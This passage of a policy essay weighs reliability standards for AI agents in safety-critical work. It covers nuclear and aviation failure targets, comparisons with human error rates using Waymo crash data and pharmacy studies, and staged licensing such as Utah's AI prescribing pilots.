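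Almost twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than an earlier reactor's. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They allowed that society could accept a less strict target for some systems, at least early in their working lives, if it openly treated this as a political decision about risk.

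### Proposals for AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) argues for a permanent exclusion. The paper, by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sorts agents into five levels by how much control they take over from people. Agents at the top level can write and run their own code beyond any constraints set in advance. The paper argues that errors become more dangerous as agents gain control, since a wrong answer can lead to a wrong choice of tool and then to a series of wrong steps. Its historical example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognized the false alarm.

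Unlike the safety engineers' argument, this one would exclude fully autonomous agents however low their failure rate. It is also narrower, since it allows agents in any role if people keep some control. It includes no estimate of how often agents fail, and the missile alarm is better evidence for cross-checking than for exclusion, because the computers stayed in use and the checks worked. Programming agents already write and run code, so whether the argument excludes them depends on which constraints count.

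In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow more directly from aviation and nuclear engineering. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment, much as aircraft systems need certification before entering service. The requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because averaging can obscure rare catastrophic failures.

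They do not say what the minimum scores should be, and their tests could not establish a very low failure rate. They ran each agent five times on 191 tasks, so even a perfect result would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 300, and only under the generous assumption that repeated runs are independent. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a precise requirement for a customer-service system that handles billing disputes. The company would need 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if they were a fair sample. Testing on that scale is sensible for billing disputes, but it shows how far ordinary commercial testing is from the aviation target.

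Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is still cautious about AI that works alone. Its first regulatory proposal on AI covers only systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). But EASA has also proposed a new version of its technical guidance that begins to explore systems whose human user is remote or absent. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. In comments reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace their decisions. Pilots have jobs at stake, but this objection doesn't depend on that, and it would rule out today's language models at any error rate.

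### People could not meet these targets either

Safety engineers say the target of one serious error in a billion hours applies to the whole system. It may seem unfair to ask this of an agent when no pilot or reactor operator could demonstrate it, but the engineers reply that people work inside systems that catch many of their mistakes. The 1% rule for pilots' health, for example, relies on a second pilot.

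Regulators applied the same reasoning to software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The station's primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, ran on about 100,000 lines of code. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society called the software too long and complex to be completely reliable. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a government minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

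The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood recounts that experts agreed the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found the weaker figure was enough, partly because the software was backed up by a much simpler, hard-wired system. Littlewood and Strigini's review gives the requirement for the station's entire protection system as 1 failure in 10 million demands. If the two systems failed independently, they would meet that requirement together as long as the software failed at most once in 1,000 demands and the backup at most once in 10,000.

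Littlewood also suggests a way to avoid assuming that two systems fail independently. A complex system's backup may be simple enough that engineers can be 99% confident it has no faults. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and its failures are unrelated to whether the backup is faultless, the pair fails at most once in a million. An agent could be the complex system. In a hospital, for example, it might set the doses on an infusion pump while a simple fixed circuit blocks any dose above a safe maximum.

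This reply is convincing, but it also narrows the exclusion. It excludes unproven agents from positions where nothing else could stop a catastrophe in time, but allows them in many dangerous workplaces where something could. The reply is also less convincing where people already do the job badly. Littlewood and Strigini themselves observe that human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients, so demanding near-perfection in surgery would lead to avoidable deaths.

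Aviation's safety target for equipment is based on the assumption that aircraft systems cause only a tenth of serious accidents, and that the rest have other causes, including crew mistakes. If an agent replaced a pilot, regulators would have to decide whether to hold it to the far stricter equipment standard or to the record of the crews it replaces.

### Agents can be tested millions of times

Fault-tolerant flight computers were expensive, so Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Copies of an agent are cheap, and a million of them could complete 10 billion hours of testing in just over a year. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, one copy would need about 32 years to reach their flight target, and 10,000 copies would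 need little more than a day. Testing an agent's decision takes longer, but even at a minute per test, 10,000 copies would need only about two years.

Testers can also reduce the number of trials by choosing cases selectively. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that concentrates on the questions a language model is most likely to get wrong, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for that selection. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same confidence. At that rate, a test that required 3 billion trials would require about 19 million. The reduction may not be as large for such rare failures, though, because the method has to learn where failures concentrate, and a system that fails once in a billion trials provides very few examples.

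The number of tests required is no longer the decisive obstacle it was in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini conceded this in their review, but argued that when simulation makes tests easy to run, the doubt shifts to the simulation itself and to whatever decides which outcomes count as failures. If an automatic grader overlooks one kind of dangerous error, even a billion tests will not reveal it.

Test cases also have to match real use very closely. Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never appears in the operating records but occasionally appears in a new application, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped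 working properly.

Agents face a much wider range of inputs. Zhao cites LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model whose accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on how testers formatted the same questions. Newer models may be less sensitive, but an operator would have to show this for the documents and requests the agent will receive. There may be too few real cases of rare emergencies to check the simulation against.

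Littlewood also recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only its failure-free operation since then. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence, testers would need about 4,600 demands without a failure after each change. For a language model, Zhao would also count changes to its instructions, its filters or the documents it can look up as creating a new version. Starting again is a minor problem if the tests run in a trusted simulation, since the operator can repeat them overnight, but a serious one if the evidence has to come from real work, because a company may replace the model before collecting enough.

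An operator can make such evidence easier to collect by starting the agent from the same state for each task. Ladkin notes that protection systems in nuclear plants often meet the independence assumption because they return to the same starting state after each use. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks comes closer to this than one that does. In the most dangerous roles, an operator might therefore have to freeze the model and erase its memory after each task, even if this makes the agent less useful.

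## The case for admitting agents that make no more harmful errors than people

When an agent is excluded from a job, either people keep doing it and making their own mistakes, or nobody does it. Supporters of a comparative standard therefore judge an agent against the people who do the work now rather than against a fixed failure target. If a regulator bans an agent that is safer than those workers, some people will suffer injuries that the agent would have avoided, though nobody can say who they are.

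Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, applies this argument to cars in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

The argument is strongest where no professional is available. Suppose an infection seriously harms 50 in every 1,000 patients in a hypothetical district with no doctor. An agent that prescribes antibiotics would reduce this to 10 but seriously harm 2 others with wrong prescriptions, for a total of 12. A rule that allowed at most one serious error per million prescriptions would exclude this agent, and 38 more people in every 1,000 would be seriously harmed.

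### How often people err

A regulator applying a comparative standard has to know how often people make harmful mistakes. Nuclear engineers estimate this with *human reliability analysis*, assigning error probabilities to human tasks much as they assign failure rates to pumps. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

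An analyst using THERP splits a job into steps, looks up the basic chance of error for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. For example, the handbook lists the chance that an operator skips an item in a long written procedure as 3 in 1,000 if the operator ticks off each item, and 1 in 100 otherwise. Extreme stress makes a skilled operator five times as likely to make an error in step-by-step work.

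THERP also allows for two people making the same mistake. If each misses a problem 1 time in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. Under THERP's "low dependence", both miss it about 1 time in 1,700, and under "high dependence", about 1 time in 200.

Jeremy Williams introduced a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in 1986. The analyst chooses the closest of several generic tasks, with error rates ranging from 55% for unfamiliar work done at speed to 1 in 50,000 for responding to a system that also has automatic supervision. The analyst then multiplies that rate to account for bad conditions, by up to 11 for a shortage of time. If the analyst judges the shortage to be at half strength, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which raises the 2% error rate for rapid, routine work to 12%.

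These figures are rough and rely heavily on expert judgment, but they suggest that the same person can err several times as often under bad conditions, even before counting fatigue. An agent might therefore be safer than a rushed pharmacist on a night shift but more dangerous than the same pharmacist on a quiet morning.

In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Bruce Carnahan sent pharmacists to 50 American pharmacies for a day each to compare filled prescriptions with the prescribers' orders. The observers found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%. Five were clinically important, about 1 in 900 prescriptions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,800. At the observed rates, pharmacies would make about 17,000 errors per million prescriptions, including 1,100 important ones. An agent that erred once in 10,000 prescriptions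 would make 100 errors of any kind per million.

Barker, Flynn and colleagues had earlier watched nurses give medicines in 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. Of 3,216 doses, 605 were wrong, although 43% of these errors were only in timing. Physicians judged 7% of the errors potentially harmful, or a little over 1% of all doses. Direct observation matters because staff don't notice or report many of their own mistakes.

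Human drivers set a much higher standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, gives the American rates for 2013 as 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Because drivers make many decisions in each mile, far fewer than one decision in 100 million ends in a death. Roads, seat belts and other drivers' reactions help keep the number low. A comparative standard would therefore be lenient for filling prescriptions but very strict for driving, where a machine safer than people would have to average less than one death per 92 million miles.

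### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis provide the largest real-world comparison between people and machines in dangerous work. Their record shows what a convincing comparison requires, but it is no evidence that language-model agents are safe, because the taxis are specialised systems with sensors and software built for one job.

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares their crashes with police records for human drivers on surface streets, weighted toward the areas where its taxis drive most. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 instead of 58.

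Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and its methods match those of a peer-reviewed study by its own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

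Companies must report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, while people often don't report their own crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, including cases they were unsure about.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
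|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Injury crashes, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The approximate intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated from the number of crashes, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The two sources define injury crashes differently, so their rates differ widely even though the reductions are almost the same.

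Part of the benefit comes from having fewer people to injure, since nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths, but that is very little evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same places and years averaged about 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so cars no safer than those drivers would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding fatal crashes over that distance.

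The results also apply only to one company's cars on certain roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven much less, so it doesn't show whether they are safe there. In November 2026, California regulators ordered the company off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all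 markets*, 2026).

### How many miles a proof needs

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three again, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one. If deaths do occur, the distance is much longer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. If the cars are actually 20% safer, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they are safer.

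Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before they went on sale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. At the time, the 55 cars in Google's project, Waymo's predecessor, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the smallest of these numbers, but that number requires driving without a fatal crash. NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car in San Francisco in January 2025. Some fatal crashes provide little evidence about how well the car drives. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a pedestrian whom another vehicle struck and threw into a Waymo car's path. But human crash statistics also include drivers who were not to blame, so a fair comparison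 has to count these cases for both. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a reduction in them. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has driven more than that and reports a much larger reduction. Larger differences are also easier to detect. If driverless cars really caused 80% fewer deaths than people, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that they were safer, compared with 215 billion miles if they caused only 5% fewer.

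A standard that admits agents once they are no worse than people is difficult to apply, because the closer an agent is to human performance, the more evidence it takes to tell whether it meets the standard. Kalra and Paddock suggest that regulators could instead allow a small margin, as the iCOMPARE trial did for doctors' hours. That takes less evidence, but someone has to decide how many extra deaths to risk.

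The other difficulty is that most of the evidence came from carrying passengers. A machine often has to do the work for some time before anyone can show that it is as safe as people, which is an argument for admitting it in stages.

### The cost of waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives would be lost by delaying driverless cars. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of American driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. These spread faster, reaching 80% of driving in 30 years, but save 580,000 lives by 2070.

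In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting, and in most it also saved more in the short run. This result depends on the cars being at least slightly safer than human drivers when they go on sale, or soon after, and on their improving with experience on the road. Waiting would do less harm with AI agents that can learn as much from simulated work as from real work.

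Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect." Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo's, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A machine that is safer on average may therefore save few lives if the public rejects it after its first serious mistake.

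### Language models compared with professionals

There is much less evidence about language models. Most comparisons with professionals measure accuracy, which counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. In the 2025 paper *First, Do NOHARM*, David Wu and colleagues instead measured potential harm, using 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible decisions in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each could help or harm the patient.

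The best of 31 language models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 12.5. But the worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test that the patient needed. An operator who watches only for dangerous actions would miss most of these omissions.

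The study supports the claim that some models give safer medical advice than some doctors, but it doesn't establish that an agent could safely do a doctor's job. The models only gave advice, whereas an agent that also entered the orders could choose the wrong patient or enter the wrong dose. The study also measured potential harm, as judged by experts, and its 100 cases are too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases.

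### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Even an agent that errs exactly as often as a person can do more harm in total, because it may do far more work. Suppose people cause harm in a share h of their actions and agents in a share a. If agents take N actions, and these replace R human actions, the expected number of harmful errors changes by

aN − hR

Harm falls only when the ratio of the agent's error rate to the human error rate is smaller than the share of the agent's actions that replace human ones. For example, an agent with half the human error rate reduces harm only if more than half of its actions replace human ones.

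Suppose people take a million actions a year and make a harmful error in one of every 10,000, or 100 a year. Agents then take over all of this work and may take on more.

| Agents' rate of harmful errors | Agents' actions per year | Harmful errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 200 |

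Equal error rates lead to equal harm only in the first row, where each agent action replaces one human action and the errors are equally severe. In the last row, the agents are ten times as reliable as people but do twice as much harm.

Waymo argues that its service would lead to more crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%. This is mistaken, because the effect depends on how many human miles each driverless mile replaces. Waymo's cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, so about 5.6 driverless miles carry the same risk of an injury crash as one human mile. If people took so many extra robotaxi trips that ten driverless miles replaced only one human mile, injury crashes would increase, even if total driving in the city grew by just a few percent. If driverless cars replaced all human driving, total driving could more than quintuple before injury crashes increased.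 Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit.

Supporters of the comparative standard can reply that extra work usually does some good. In the district without a doctor, every harmful prescribing error would be an additional one, because nobody wrote prescriptions there before, but the patients would still be much better off overall. This is a good reply when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. It is weaker when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian on a trip the passenger would not otherwise have taken.

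### Rare disasters and unfamiliar mistakes

An average taken from past records can miss rare disasters. Suppose people in some job cause 100 deaths a year, while agents would cause 50 but also have a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000. The agents' expected toll is 50 + (1% × 10,000) = 150 deaths a year, so they are more dangerous than people. But ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of including no such failure, and the agents would then look twice as safe as people.

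A supporter of the comparative standard could say that the regulator should count expected deaths, including those from disasters, and that people cause disasters too. This is right in principle, but the largest term in the sum, deaths from disasters, would be a guess, especially as copies of one agent can fail together. The standard is therefore much easier to defend for jobs where a single error can harm only a few people and someone would quickly notice a run of similar errors. Filling prescriptions may be such a job, unlike controlling a power grid.

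Agents may also make different mistakes from people, which makes their mistakes harder to foresee. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, according to The Robot Report. Waymo said it had fully installed a software fix by November 17, 2025, but federal regulators found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. A year later, they opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. People illegally pass school buses too, but a software fault can affect many cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit.

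A machine can crash less often than people do and still have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash makes up a smaller share of the total if it falls by more than the total does. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human rate, while rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from people.

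A simple explanation for this is that a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid other crashes. Robotaxis could also surprise the drivers behind them, but Teoh and colleagues estimated that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although that difference could be due to chance.

The unfamiliar mistakes that AI agents make are a good reason to investigate new failures quickly and to redesign safeguards meant for human errors, but a weaker reason to exclude the agents. Being unfamiliar does not make a mistake more harmful to a patient, and if such mistakes are rare enough, patients are safer overall.

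### Which person to compare with

The average worker may be the wrong standard. The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a self-driving car can beat it and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend might reasonably want the stricter comparison. The average is more relevant to a regulator deciding what to allow across a city, if the machines would replace drivers of all kinds.

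The comparison also depends on the vehicles, since newer cars have better safety features. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, covering 25 million miles, that found 92% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, its cars had 90% fewer, so the stricter comparison made little difference.

An agent should also have to match professionals who use AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, compared clinicians with and without a tool that warned them of possible mistakes, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. If clinicians with such a tool make fewer harmful errors than an agent alone, replacing them with the agent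 would increase harm, even if the agent is safer than an unaided clinician.

Pairing a clinician with an agent costs more than using the agent alone, and a district without a doctor can't do it. It may not be the safest option either, since a clinician may overrule good advice or accept bad advice. The Kenyan study did not include an agent working alone, so it doesn't show which would be safer. Waymo's record also involves a combination, since its cars can request help from a person at a remote center in unusual situations.

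## The case for licensing agents in stages

Nobody can show that an agent meets a failure target, or is as safe as the people it replaces, until it has done a lot of real work. Licensing in stages would let it do that work under supervision. The agent would start with few powers while someone checked everything it did, and it would gain more as its record grew. The most detailed proposals come from medicine, where new doctors already progress this way.

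### The proposals

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose licences for agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Alon Bergman argues that the United States is short of tens of thousands of physicians, and that tools for the remaining ones cannot close the gap. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he describes how an agent would get a licence to work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

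1. The agent takes all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human test-takers.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does. Human clinicians review its cases, and it has to perform adequately over a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It hands over any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope.
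4. The licence expires after one or two years unless the regulator renews it, and monitoring continues throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department to run the system. Fees from developers would fund it, and its certificates would bind the states.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed a similar system a few months earlier. A summary by Penn LDI sets out the parallels with human licensing. Selected health systems would supervise the agent's "residency", and the agent would retake an updated set of tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, order changes to the model, or suspend or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be legally responsible for riskier work under a restricted licence, while the developer would be responsible for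 lower-risk work that the agent does more independently.

Others want the states to issue the licences. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for American state lawmakers, has a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make AI a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would also bar regulations from protecting the economic interests of the people now doing the work. Bergman would prefer that states set rules on supervision and scope but not certify competence.

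These proposals require the most checking when regulators know least about the agent. If the agent makes many serious mistakes, the supervising clinicians should catch most of them, and the regulator learns of the problem with limited harm. How well this works depends on how many cases each stage includes and what the reviewers look for.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is already trying something similar. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. This is not a licence, and the office can end the arrangement at any time for any reason. At first, a clinician usually checks each tool's decisions before they take effect, and the tool must reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians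 before the checks become lighter.

The first such product, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions. A patient photographs the pill bottle or its label and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physicians were to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can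 move on.

Since October 2026, Utah has allowed a second company, Nolla Health, to use an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system examines photographs of an adult patient's face and other clinical data, then chooses from a list of approved topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). It does not treat severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

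In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

The pilots' position under federal law is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal program.

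### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes Doctronic's results for its first five months, which were published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician instead asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

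The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. Only cases that the first physician had questioned went to a second, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. A dangerous renewal that the first physician wrongly approved would count as a success. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

The system did not renew the prescription in the other 28% of cases. Of its referrals to physicians for clinical reasons, reviewers called 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients who need their medicine, but it could also let through more renewals that a physician should have stopped, and the earlier results would not show how many.

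Agreement rates are also a poor measure of harm, since a disagreement may concern a trivial point. The office's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is more useful. About three months after the launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the cases in which physicians disagreed with its system as more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

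Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, clinicians could disagree with the system about almost 4 of the first 100 patients, which may be harmless if they disagree over which of two mild creams to use.

### What a few hundred cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the cases they review. The table shows the highest rate of serious errors compatible with that result at 95% confidence, calculated using the rule of three.

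| Stage | Patients reviewed | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors per million patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| Doctronic, original first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Nolla, second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Doctronic, second stage | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

The true rates may be far lower, but these stages cannot show that. They can detect a plainly bad system. An agent that makes a serious error with 1 patient in 20 has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 patients without one, compared with about a 90% chance for an agent that makes one with 1 patient in 1,000.

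A clean record over 250 prescriptions, which is consistent with a serious-error rate of up to 1.2%, may be good enough for acne. The worst likely outcome of a wrong cream is a skin reaction that clears up when the patient stops using it, and Nolla's system can't prescribe anything stronger. Such a record is much weaker evidence for some medicines on Doctronic's original list, which included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If only 10 of the first 250 patients had taken blood thinners, a clean record would have been consistent with a serious-error rate of up to 26% for those drugs. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines was therefore an improvement, though a possible error rate of 1.2% is still high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

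The figures also hold only if physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double. The limits also depend on the number of cases reviewed. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the original agreement required reviewing all of them. With 1,000 patients, a 10% check would cover only about 100, so the limit would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

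The last stage relies on sampling, which is good at finding common errors but bad at finding rare ones. Suppose a system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, or about ten a month. A 10% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of these errors, and a 5% sample has a 39% chance. With either sample size, reviewers never learn about most of the affected patients unless those patients complain or fall ill.

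### Products and professionals

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison between agents and clinicians. He set out in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026 six principles for overseeing medical agents. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, describes the first two as a reply to the licensing proposals. Sharfstein writes that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician. He wants regulators to check companies' claims independently and pay close attention to the conditions in which people use an agent.

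Doctors earn money from their work too, so the profit motive is only part of the difference. But a company has a strong reason to present its product well, and it usually holds the data. In its application to Utah, Doctronic called its product the "world's best artificial intelligence health assistant" and cited a study its founders had helped write. The companies also supplied the published agreement rates for both Utah systems. A licensing office could deal with this by running its own tests, and Utah now says outside evaluators will examine new proposals.

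Sharfstein's point about reach is harder to answer. Doctronic told Utah that its general health chatbot served tens of thousands of people a day. At a serious error rate of 0.6%, the highest rate consistent with a clean second stage at Nolla, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would make about one serious error every eight days. An agent that sees 20,000 patients a day would make 120 a day. A doctor's licence doesn't need to limit the number of patients because the length of the working day already does.

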